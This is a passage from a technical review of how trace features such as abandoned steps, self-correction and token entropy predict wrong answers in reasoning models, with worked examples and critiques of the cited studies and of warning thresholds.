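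The researchers also report that backtracks were usually longer in right traces, and suggest that the model explores fewer paths in more depth in those traces. But they calculate "backtrack length" by dividing the length of the trace by its number of keywords, which does not measure how long the model spent on an abandoned path. For R1-Distill-32B on mathematics, it was 117 tokens in right traces and 63 in wrong ones, which means that right traces had about 9 keywords per 1,000 tokens and wrong ones about 16.

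### The failed-step fraction

A graph can show how much of a trace the model abandoned. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, redraw each trace as a graph with a box for each distinct step. An arrow joins two steps if the later one uses information from the earlier one. A new attempt branches off from the step where it restarts rather than from the dead end before it. Claude also coloured each step to show whether it belonged to a successful or a failed attempt.

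Applied to the invented trace, the procedure might give six steps:

| Step | Follows from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem statement | – | kept |
| 2. Pair the numbers; each pair makes 21 | 1 | kept |
| 3. There are 20 pairs, so the sum is 420 | 2 | failed |
| 4. There are 10 pairs, so the sum is 210 | 2 | kept |
| 5. The formula also gives 210 | 1, 4 | kept |
| 6. Final answer: 210 | 4, 5 | kept |

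The failed-step fraction is

failed-step fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps

which here is 1/6, or about 0.17. A failed step is one that the model abandoned, whether or not it was wrong. If the model had kept 420 to the end, the answer would be wrong but the fraction would be zero.

The fraction depends on how Claude divides the trace into boxes. If Claude split step 2 into two boxes, the fraction would fall to 1/7, and giving more checks their own boxes would lower it further. Every diagram compiled, but that shows only that Claude wrote valid code. The comparison with human labels covered the review ratio, not the diagrams.

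Feng and colleagues tested the fraction on ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Each model answered 300 competition mathematics problems from a dataset called HARP and the GPQA-Diamond questions, 16 times each. For each feature, they then calculated

correlation of (feature − its average for the question) with (correctness − its average for the question)

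where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the averages makes this a within-question comparison.

A higher failed-step fraction was associated with wrong answers in all ten models and on both datasets, and every correlation was statistically significant. Longer traces and higher review ratios were also associated with wrong answers in most models, but less consistently. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more review was associated with right answers on mathematics, while a higher failed-step fraction was still associated with wrong ones. The timing of the first failed step made little or no difference.

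These results don't show how useful the fraction would be for judging a single answer. The researchers report the correlations as colours in a chart and give no AUROC, so the fraction can't be compared with other signals. With 2,000 traces, even a correlation as weak as 0.044 would be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also tested each feature separately, so it is unclear how much of the fraction's predictive value would remain after controlling for length.

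Differences in temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, might explain part of the correlation. The researchers ran most models at four temperatures, and a high temperature might cause both more abandoned steps and more wrong answers. Temperature can't explain all of the correlation, because it also held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran at only one temperature.

### Choosing traces with few failed steps

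Feng and colleagues next used each feature to choose among 64 attempts at the same question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, choosing the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, though the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 10%. Choosing this way also improved accuracy for every model on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing by length or review ratio usually helped less, and choosing the shortest trace did not help gpt-oss-120B on AIME.

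If the AIME gains are in percentage points, they amount to between two and four more problems solved out of 30. The error bars don't reflect the small number of problems, because the researchers resampled the attempts at each problem but always used the same 30 problems.

On another 180 HARP problems, the results were similar except for Qwen, for which choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. Alternatively, the selected traces may have been empty or incomplete.

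The researchers call this test causal, but choosing a trace doesn't change what is in it. The gains show that the fraction can help predict which attempts at the same question are better, but not that abandoned steps cause errors.

### Removing the failed branches

Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the traces. They took 80 wrong HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, and cut each one off just after a failed branch. They made a second version without the branch and a third with a short summary in its place. The model then continued each version eight times. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

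| Model | Branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt still influences the model's reasoning after the model abandons it.

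However, the experiment used only traces that had ended wrong, and removing almost any passage from the end of such a trace might help. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at some point in a trace. The next passage raises the chance to 80% in half of all attempts and lowers it to 20% in the other half, so it does no harm on average. Four-fifths of the attempts that end wrong come from the half where the chance fell. Continuing all the wrong traces from after the passage would therefore succeed only 32% of the time (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%), while removing the passage would restore the chance to 50%.

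A suitable control would remove passages of the same length that were not failed branches, or repeat the experiment on traces that reached the right answer. The paper reports neither. The summaries provide some separate evidence that a failed attempt can mislead the model. For gpt-oss-120B, adding a summary of the first failed branch lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 29.5%, which undid most of the gain from removing the branch. In the other three cases, the summary lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

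### Self-correction and right answers

Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite association for self-correction. Their text models answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the trace contained a self-correction and 58.9% when it did not, a 12.4-point difference. Considering alternatives was associated with a difference of only 1.0 point, which is a good reason to measure it separately from backtracking.

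Question difficulty doesn't explain the result. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking attempted MATH-500 problems repeatedly, 132 problems had some traces with self-correction and some without. On these problems, traces with self-correction were right 26.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 33.4). The difference was 7.8 points for the matching model without reasoning training.

The association between self-correction and correct answers may be weaker in larger models. In a family of Qwen models that also handle images, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. But when seven frontier models answered the GPQA-Diamond questions, responses with self-correction were still right 14.1 points more often than those without it.

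Nyandwi and colleagues attribute these results to recovery. They define the recovery rate as the share of right answers among traces in which the judge found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error. The table gives the rates in percent, first for three text-only benchmarks and then for three that include images.

| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
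| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| LogiQA2 | 11.1 | 24.5 |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MathVista | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| MMMU | 32.9 | 33.8 |

The reasoning models recovered more than twice as often on three of the benchmarks, but less than half as often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning. Among all traces with a detected failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher for those with self-correction than for those without.

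Many of these recoveries are lucky guesses, right answers reached by wrong reasoning, rather than repaired mistakes. The judge's list of failures includes lucky guesses, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. About 12% of the reasoning models' responses on MATH-500 were right despite a detected failure, a share calculated from the accuracy figures. The judge marked 7.9% of responses as lucky guesses, so these make up roughly two-thirds of the recoveries. Self-correction was also more common in lucky guesses (46.2%) than in traces with sound reasoning (24.0%).

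The judge's access to the right answer is a greater problem for labeling self-correction than for labeling doubt. Whether a revision counts as a correction can depend on whether it helped, so the judge may be less likely to label a revision a correction when the final answer is wrong. This could account for some of the 12.4 and 26.7 points.

### Backtracking without text

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) measured backtracking without relying on a judge. They studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything before it answers. After each of 30 passes, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the four options of a multiple-choice question. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row, another later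 led for at least three, and the second became the final answer.

The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was "34%" higher than in the rest. Cui and Ye don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, but a relative increase is more plausible. The option the model adopted after backtracking was right 52% of the time, so a relative increase implies about 39% accuracy without backtracking. A difference in points would imply about 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

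In 72% of backtracks, the option the model abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". The study covers one small model and 260 questions, and it doesn't compare attempts at the same question. Still, it shows that backtracking can accompany right answers even when no word list or judge is used to measure it.

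### How backtracking can point either way

A model that backtracks has usually made a mistake and detected it. The mistake makes a wrong answer more likely, but detecting it lets the model try to correct it. How often the correction succeeds determines which effect is stronger.

Suppose that 40 of 100 traces contain a slip. The model detects 28 of the slips (70%) and backtracks, but the other 12 go undetected and lead to wrong answers. The model also backtracks in 3 traces that have no slip and still gets the right answer. In total, 31 traces contain backtracking and 69 do not.

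| | Repairs 95% of noticed slips | Repairs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking traces that end wrong | 1.4 of 31 (4.5%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Other traces that end wrong | 12 of 69 (17.4%) | 12 of 69 (17.4%) |

Backtracking is a sign of a right answer at the higher repair rate and a wrong answer at the lower one, although the model makes and detects the same number of slips in both cases. The two groups have equal error rates when the model repairs about 81% of detected slips.

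Even at a single repair rate, the two kinds of measure can give opposite results. In the 95% case, if a successful repair or a needless reversal involves one backtrack and a trace with an unsuccessful repair contains five, the 86.6 right traces average 0.34 backtracks (29.6 in total) and the 13.4 wrong traces average 0.52 (7 in total). Wrong traces then have more backtracks on average, as in Hassid and colleagues' counts, but a trace with at least one backtrack is more likely to be right than one with none, as with Nyandwi and colleagues' yes-or-no label. A failed-step fraction would behave like the count if unsuccessful repairs took up more of the trace.

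Repair rates probably also vary with problem difficulty. Feng and colleagues found that abandoned steps were most consistently linked to errors on the harder HARP problems. On easier ones, the results for review and length were mixed, and more review sometimes correlated with correct answers in DeepSeek models. Nyandwi and colleagues' 26.7-point advantage for self-correction comes from MATH-500, where their model answered most questions correctly and may have repaired most of its errors.

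The example also assumes that needless reversals end in right answers, which isn't always true. Aneesh and colleagues told their chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether it was or not. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 has also rejected right answers while checking them, without such a prompt. If the three needless reversals in the example ended in wrong answers, 14% of the backtracking traces would be wrong even at the 95% repair rate, not far below the 17.4% for the other traces.

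## Token entropy

Trace length, hesitation markers and backtracking all come from the text of a trace. Token entropy comes from the probabilities behind the text, so it needs no word list and no judge. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

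Suppose a model has just written "5 × 4 =" and gives "20" a probability of 99% and one other token 1%. The entropy is −(0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log 0.01), or 0.056 nats. At the start of the next sentence, the model might give "So" and "Wait" a probability of 50% each. The entropy is then −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5), or 0.693 nats. An even split among four tokens would give 1.386 nats.

### Four quantities with one name

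Researchers use "entropy" for several predictors. Mean entropy averages H over every token in a trace or response. Answer entropy covers only the final answer. An entropy profile describes how H changes from the start of a trace to the end.

The fourth quantity is the same formula applied to whole answers from repeated attempts. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, the probabilities are 5/8 and 3/8, and the entropy is 0.66 nats. This measure is closely related to sample agreement and also requires several full traces.

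Some studies replace entropy with a simpler quantity, the average of −log p over the tokens the model wrote. In the "5 × 4" example, −log p is 0.01 when the model writes "20" and 4.6 when it writes the other token. The average of these two values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is the entropy, 0.056. Over a long trace, the two measures will be close if the software picks tokens with the model's own probabilities. Most evaluations favour likely tokens somewhat more than those probabilities do, which makes the simpler measure lower than the true entropy.

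### Mean entropy in right and wrong answers

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that doesn't produce the long traces of a reasoning model. Mean token entropy was 0.177 nats in right responses and 0.371 in wrong ones, and it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.746. The AUROC was lower for the highest entropy at any single token (0.677) and for the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens (0.724).

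Averages this low mean the model was nearly certain of most tokens. If every token were like one of the two in the example above, about a fifth of the tokens in right responses and about half of the tokens in wrong responses would be even splits.

Ding and colleagues also compared right and wrong responses to the same problem, which holds question difficulty constant. The model gave both kinds of response to 463 of the 500 problems, and on 88% of these the wrong responses had higher mean entropy. The median difference was 84%.

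However, the 88% overstates how well entropy separates two individual responses. That figure comes from comparing the average entropy of all the right responses to a problem with the average of all the wrong ones, and averaging removes much of the noise. Suppose every problem had ten right and ten wrong responses, and entropy followed the two bell curves used earlier for trace length. The averages would then be in the expected order with probability Φ(d√5). If that probability is 88%, the shift d is 0.53 standard deviations and the within-question AUROC is about 0.65. The true AUROC could be higher, because many problems probably had far fewer than ten responses of one kind.

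The model's wrong responses had the highest entropy on problems it usually solved, and lower entropy on problems it usually got wrong. Entropy is therefore better at detecting occasional errors than errors the model makes nearly every time.

In *Know What You Know*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared entropy in the trace with entropy in the final reply for two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems from the two models and measured entropy as the average of −log p. The table gives the AUROCs.

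| Model | Trace | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.700 | 0.738 |

Token entropy in the reply was the better predictor of wrong answers in both models. The reply is everything these models write after the trace, usually a short worked solution and the result. The figures pool all the problems. The researchers had eight attempts at each problem but do not report a comparison between attempts at the same problem, so some of the signal may reflect problem difficulty.

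Length is less likely to explain the reply's AUROC. Zhao and colleagues plotted the entropy of replies against their length and saw no strong relation. Wrong replies tended to have higher entropy than right ones of similar length. They did not make the same plot for traces.

Training can change whether wrong responses have higher or lower entropy than right ones. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any reinforcement learning, wrong responses averaged 0.020 nats less entropy than right ones, the opposite of what Ding and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter version. After training with GRPO, wrong responses averaged 0.011 nats more. Zhao and colleagues' variant of GRPO, which reinforces confident right answers more strongly and penalises uncertain wrong answers less, widened the gap to 0.048 nats.

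### Forking tokens

Most tokens in a trace are almost fully determined by the text before them, like the "20" after "5 × 4 =". At a few points, several continuations are plausible, and the choice may decide which approach the model takes. Tokens with high average entropy are called forking tokens. Devic and colleagues note that they often coincide with words such as "maybe" and "wait", which links entropy to hesitation markers.

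Researchers turn forking tokens into a predictor by averaging the entropy of each vocabulary token over many traces and listing the tokens with the highest averages. They then score a new trace by counting how often the listed tokens occur in it. Devic and colleagues found that these counts predict errors about as well as trace length does, and that they become useful only after reasoning training.

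With a list of 50 tokens, the rank correlation between the count and trace length was above 0.8, so the two signals largely overlap. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* attributes the count's success to length, but its evidence is the length-controlled test of hedging words in Qwen3-8B, not a test of forking tokens. Devic and colleagues also found that tokens with higher average entropy were more useful signs of uncertainty. That suggests entropy matters too, because if the counts reflected only length, a common low-entropy word should predict errors just as well.

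A high-entropy token is not necessarily a fork in the reasoning. A model split evenly between "So" and "Therefore" has an entropy of 0.693 nats, although the choice probably doesn't affect the answer. Ding and colleagues describe a stricter test by Bigelow and colleagues (2025), who had a model continue from alternative tokens and checked whether the outcomes differed. This test identifies real forks but requires many extra continuations.

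There is also evidence from training that high-entropy positions matter. Wang and colleagues (2025) restricted reinforcement learning to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and the results matched or exceeded those of training on every token, according to *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### How entropy changes over a trace

Mean entropy doesn't show whether a model settled on an approach. A trace whose entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats can have the same mean as one that stays at 0.3.

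Jiang and colleagues plotted the running mean of token entropy (the average over all tokens up to a given point) for attempts at AIME 2024 problems. It declined after an initial exploratory stretch in correct traces but stayed high in incorrect ones. They averaged the curves from 16 random samples of attempts and did not report an AUROC. The curves also pool all 30 problems, so most of the correct traces will have come from the easier ones, and the decline may partly reflect how easy those problems were.

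They describe the pattern as more frequent and larger drops in entropy between neighbouring tokens, but that is a different claim. Entropies of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 contain drops that add up to 1.6 nats, with no overall decline. Over any trace,

sum of drops = sum of rises + first entropy − last entropy

so a trace with many large drops must have nearly as many large rises. In Ding and colleagues' data, the largest rise was bigger in wrong responses, at 2.66 nats compared with 1.91. The running means support a link between right answers and a gradual decline more than a link with sudden drops.

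In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of a trace's uncertainty curve predicts errors. They calculated three scores at every token: entropy, a score based only on the chosen token's probability, and an estimate of how well the training data support the prediction. They calculated each score for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They summarised each curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

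The researchers trained a separate classifier on these 30 numbers for each model and dataset. The table compares the classifiers' AUROC with that of self-certainty, an existing measure that needs no training. Self-certainty averages how far each set of next-token probabilities is from uniform. ProntoQA contains small logic puzzles.

| Model | GSM8K: classifier | GSM8K: self-certainty | ProntoQA: classifier | ProntoQA: self-certainty |
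|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The highest value, 0.807, is for Qwen2.5, which the researchers place between ordinary and reasoning models. The last two rows show the reasoning models, R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B. On GSM8K, the classifier improved on self-certainty by 0.083 for R1-Distill-1.5B but not at all for Qwen3-0.6B. On ProntoQA, it improved on self-certainty by about 0.05 for both, less than the variation between test folds. Unlike a simple average, the classifier also requires a set of traces with known answers.

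The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. Stopping bad attempts that early could save computation. But each model attempted each question only once, so the classifier may be detecting questions that are hard for the model rather than attempts that have already gone wrong.

In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) sampled 128 traces per question from R1-Distill-1.5B and trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The network saw neither the question nor the text. When given data for only 64 consecutive tokens, it generally predicted better the closer those tokens were to the end. If the final tokens include the model's reply, this agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that AUROC was higher for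 the reply than for the trace.

### Why a wrong answer can look certain

A model can use the whole trace when it writes its final answer. If the trace on the sum of 1 to 20 had kept its mistaken result of 420, the model would write "420" after "The sum is" with a probability close to 1, because the trace already contains that number. This low entropy shows that the answer follows from the trace, not that the trace is right or that another attempt would reach the same answer.

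A standard identity separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

H(answer) = average H(answer after a given trace) + I(answer; trace)

The left side is the uncertainty before the model starts writing. I, the mutual information, is the part that disappears once the model has written a particular trace. Suppose a model takes a correct approach in 60% of attempts and a mistaken one in 40%, and either approach leads to its matching answer with 99% probability and to the other answer with 1%. The entropy is 0.056 nats after the trace and 0.674 nats over all attempts, so measuring it at the answer detects only about 8% of the uncertainty. The rest arises earlier, when the model chooses its approach, and is visible in the answers only when several are sampled.

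Althoubi's results for eight models fit this account. Depending on the model, the average AUROC was between 0.828 and 0.879 for the entropy of eight sampled answers, and between 0.453 and 0.621 for the average entropy of the answer tokens in a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues' higher figures for the reply are not directly comparable, because a written solution leaves more room for uncertainty than a number or an option letter.

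Answer-token entropy was also an unstable predictor of wrong answers. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the AUROC was 0.803 on AIME but 0.389 on MATH-500, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. Both benchmarks contain open-ended mathematics problems, so answer format can't explain the difference.

Attempts without an answer might explain part of the difference. They made up about 35% of this model's errors on AIME, and Althoubi doesn't describe how the score treats them. If they all counted as maximally doubtful, the correction used earlier for truncated traces would lower the AUROC on AIME to about 0.70, still far above 0.389.

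The direction differed between models even on the same benchmark. On MATH-500, all four Qwen3 configurations scored between 0.586 and 0.618, while the two Olmo and two Gemma models scored between 0.389 and 0.478. A developer can't assume that low entropy at the answer is a good sign without checking it for the specific model and kind of question.

Sampling several answers also fails to reveal an error if the model makes the same mistake every time. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen samples per question and distinguished errors that appeared in every sample from those that didn't. Semantic entropy detected the inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.882, but the AUROC for consistent errors was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. Reasoning may make consistent errors a larger share of the mistakes a model still makes, since Althoubi's two Qwen3 models repeated the same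 wrong answer more often with reasoning on.

### When confidence at the answer points the wrong way

Althoubi also reports that turning reasoning on can reverse the meaning of answer log-probability. This is the logarithm of the probability the model gave its answer, so it is high when the model looks certain. In the linear model that combined six signals, a positive weight means that a more probable answer counts as more likely to be right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, it was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on.

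All four reasoning models had a negative weight, and three of the four other models had a positive one. Althoubi suggests that the log-probability after a long trace measures how firmly the trace committed the model to an answer. If so, a high log-probability is not reassuring, because the model can also commit firmly to a wrong answer.

This explains why the signal might become useless, but doesn't fully explain why it would reverse. The weights come from a model that also includes sample agreement and a probe of the internal states. A negative weight means that, among answers with similar values for the other signals, the more probable ones were more often wrong. Log-probability alone could still have an AUROC of 0.5 or higher. Althoubi gives no confidence intervals for the weights and did not predict the reversal.

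The result may also be specific to MATH-500, the only benchmark used to fit the weights. With reasoning on, a log-probability score for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC 0.141 higher on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. A combined score that penalizes probable answers could therefore worsen predictions on other benchmarks.

### Long, low-entropy runs

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some long runs had low mean entropy throughout and still ended in a wrong answer. It tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on competition mathematics and difficult science and general questions. The models answered either directly or through software that let them run tools, and such runs occurred in both settings. Entropy also often fell after a tool returned its output, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

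The study shows these patterns in plots and gives no AUROC, so it doesn't establish how common such runs are. A plausible reason for the fall in entropy is that a tool's output gives the model something definite to copy or build on. The output will still look definite if the model used the tool to compute the wrong thing.

Repetition could also lower the mean entropy. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens at 0.4 nats, gets stuck, and repeats itself for 9,000 tokens at 0.02 nats. The mean falls from 0.4 to 0.058, so the run would look confident by mean entropy but suspect by length. On one benchmark of hard questions, a language model used to label errors identified repetitive cycles in 37% of the wrong attempts made with OpenCode, one of the tool-running programs. Zhou, Li and colleagues do not report whether these were the low-entropy runs.

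### Who can compute entropy

Calculating exact entropy requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them during generation with little extra computation. Grünefeld and colleagues' third measure takes more computation because it requires a gradient calculation at each token.

Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and others return none. With a partial list, researchers can rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and compute an approximate entropy, as Zhou, Li and colleagues did. The approximation misses uncertainty spread over the remaining tokens. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and another twenty have 1% each, the full entropy is 1.55 nats, but rescaling the top two alone gives 0.56. The average of −log p requires only the probability of each token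 the model wrote.

Of these measures, a user who sees only the text can compute just the count of forking tokens. Compiling the list of forking tokens requires token probabilities, but counting them requires only the visible trace.

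## Turning the correlation into a warning

To warn a user, a system has to turn a score into a yes-or-no decision about each answer. How often its warnings are right depends on the AUROC, the cut-off and the model's error rate. The bell-curve model used earlier for trace length gives rough figures. It assumes two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart.

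### How many warnings would be right

A cut-off at the mean score of the wrong answers flags half of them and a share Φ(−d) of the right answers. For an AUROC of 0.75, d is 0.954 and that share is 17%. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, the cut-off produces about 203 warnings, 50 of them on wrong answers. The table repeats the calculation for other AUROCs.

| AUROC | Warnings | On wrong answers | On right answers | Error rate without a warning |
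|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 256 | 50 | 206 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 203 | 50 | 153 | 6.3% |
| 0.85 | 114 | 50 | 64 | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 50 | 9 | 5.3% |

A better score produces fewer false warnings but hardly changes the error rate among answers without a warning, because this cut-off always misses half of the errors. A lower cut-off catches more errors, but to catch 80 of the 100 at an AUROC of 0.75, the system would have to issue about 490 warnings, 410 of them false. The error rate among the unflagged answers would fall to 3.9%.

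Warnings also become less reliable as the model improves. With an AUROC of 0.75 and a cut-off that catches half of the errors, about 56% of warnings are right if the model gets 30% of questions wrong, but only 6% are right if it gets 2% wrong. Trace length had an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where the model got 4.3% of its answers wrong. By the same calculation, catching half of those errors would take about 76 warnings per 1,000 answers, and only 22 would be right.

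Real scores need not follow bell curves, so an extreme cut-off can work better than the AUROC suggests. Among Zhai and colleagues' 450 DeepSeek-R1 traces, flagging the longest tenth would have produced 45 warnings and caught 25 wrong answers. Under the bell-curve model, with the same AUROC and error rate, catching as many would take about 60 warnings. But some of those long traces may have been wrong only because they reached the token limit.

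Braun and colleagues measured how often flagged answers were wrong. The three models they tested got about 25% of questions wrong, so random warnings would be right about 25% of the time. Warnings based on trace length were right 41.8% of the time and warnings from the authors' own method 45.5%, averaged over cut-offs that catch different shares of the errors. They caution that their method is "not a calibrated safety detector" and should not replace independent verification.

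### A rule with two stages

Besides scoring answers, Pandey and colleagues tested SELFDOUBT, a complete rule for accepting or deferring them. Its first stage accepts any answer whose trace contains no hedging words. The researchers switched this stage off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because only two of its 90 calibration traces had no hedging.

The second stage scores the remaining answers by combining the hedge-to-verify ratio with verbalized confidence:

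s = (average ratio − ratio) / SD of ratio + (confidence − average confidence) / SD of confidence

The averages and standard deviations (SD) come from the model's 90 calibration traces. The rule accepts an answer if s is at least 0.

Suppose a model's ratio averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its confidence averages 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An answer with a ratio of 1.0 and a confidence of 95% scores −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so the rule accepts it. At 85% confidence, the same answer would score −0.5 and the rule would defer.

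Across seven models and three benchmarks, the two stages together accepted 70.7% of answers. Accuracy on those answers was 89.7%, compared with 80.5% on all answers.

Based on these figures, a warning system using the rule would flag 293 out of 1,000 answers, of which about 122 would be wrong and 171 right. It would miss another 73 wrong answers. The rule would therefore catch about 63% of the errors, but more than half of its warnings would be false.

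Pandey and colleagues compared their score with others by keeping the first stage the same and changing only the score in the second. Averaged over all levels of coverage, accuracy was 0.894 with their score, 0.883 with semantic entropy, 0.873 with trace length plus confidence, and 0.825 with a random order. They don't report the accuracy of any other score at 70.7% coverage.

The new score's advantage over length plus confidence is doubtful. Without the first stage, it averaged 0.899 against 0.879, but it did better in only 11 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. One combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash on BBH, accounts for 0.016 of the 0.020 difference. Length plus confidence averaged only 0.371 there, although its AUROC was 0.770, higher than the new score's 0.640. The 0.371 is hard to reconcile with that 0.770 and may be an error.

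The bell-curve model can estimate the missing comparison. With an AUROC of 0.790, the average for SELFDOUBT's combined score, it predicts 89.8% accuracy at 70.7% coverage, which almost exactly matches the measured value. It predicts 89.3% for length plus confidence and 86.4% for length alone. If these estimates are right, a system could get most of the 9.2-point gain without counting hedging words.

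A threshold of 0 doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. It accepts answers whose traces look better than the average calibration trace, whether the model gets 95% or 50% of such questions right. The calibration traces came from the same three benchmarks as the test questions. When the researchers built the word lists from a different benchmark, the AUROC fell by 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by an average of 0.3 points for the other models, but this didn't test whether the threshold transfers to a new benchmark.

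### Why a score can fail in a vote

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests whether such scores improve a different decision, the choice among several answers to the same question. For each problem, Althoubi held a vote among each model's eight answers, giving more weight to those with better scores. Six versions of the vote used one signal each, including trace length, hedging and token entropy, and a seventh combined all six. With eight models and five benchmarks, that made 280 combinations.

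None of the weighted votes was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Weights rarely change the outcome because a majority of wrong answers can win even when the ranking is perfect, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of five answers. Voting also leaves few wrong results to correct. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its answers right on only 3.4% of MATH-500 problems. When all eight answers were wrong, no weighting could have helped.

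A score that can't improve a vote may still support a useful warning. If the score reflects only question difficulty, it gives all eight answers the same weight and leaves the vote unchanged, but it can still trigger a warning on hard questions. A warning can also help when all eight answers are wrong, because the user can look for the answer elsewhere.

Althoubi limits the conclusion to weighted voting. The experiment did not test methods that discard the least confident attempts before the vote.

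### Moving a score to another model or task

Choosing a sensible cut-off requires knowing how likely an answer is to be wrong. If checking an answer takes a user one minute and relying on a wrong one wastes ten, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. Estimating that chance from a token count requires answers already known to be right or wrong, and the relationship found for one model may not hold for another.

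Althoubi fitted the six-signal score on one model family and tested it on another. The score performed nearly as well in five of the six transfers, with an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864, compared with 0.819 to 0.870 when it was fitted and tested on the same family.

Calibration was much worse when the score was fitted on a different model family. On the Olmo-3 models, expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy among answers with similar predictions, was 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 and 0.343 for one fitted on Gemma-3. The score fitted on Gemma-3 still ranked answers well, but its predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points.

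Combining the six signals did not help on new benchmarks either. Althoubi fitted the combination on MATH-500 and compared it with sample agreement alone on the other four benchmarks. The combination's AUROC was 0.0003 lower on average, and it did worse in five of the eight models. But sample agreement is a demanding standard because it already uses eight answers per question, so this result doesn't rule out the gains that Devic and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues found from combining length or hedging with verbalized confidence in a single attempt.

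A developer who has labelled examples from the intended use can choose a threshold that limits the error rate with a statistical guarantee. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for reasoning models. It sets a confidence threshold using one response per calibration question, and the model declines to answer when its confidence is below the threshold.

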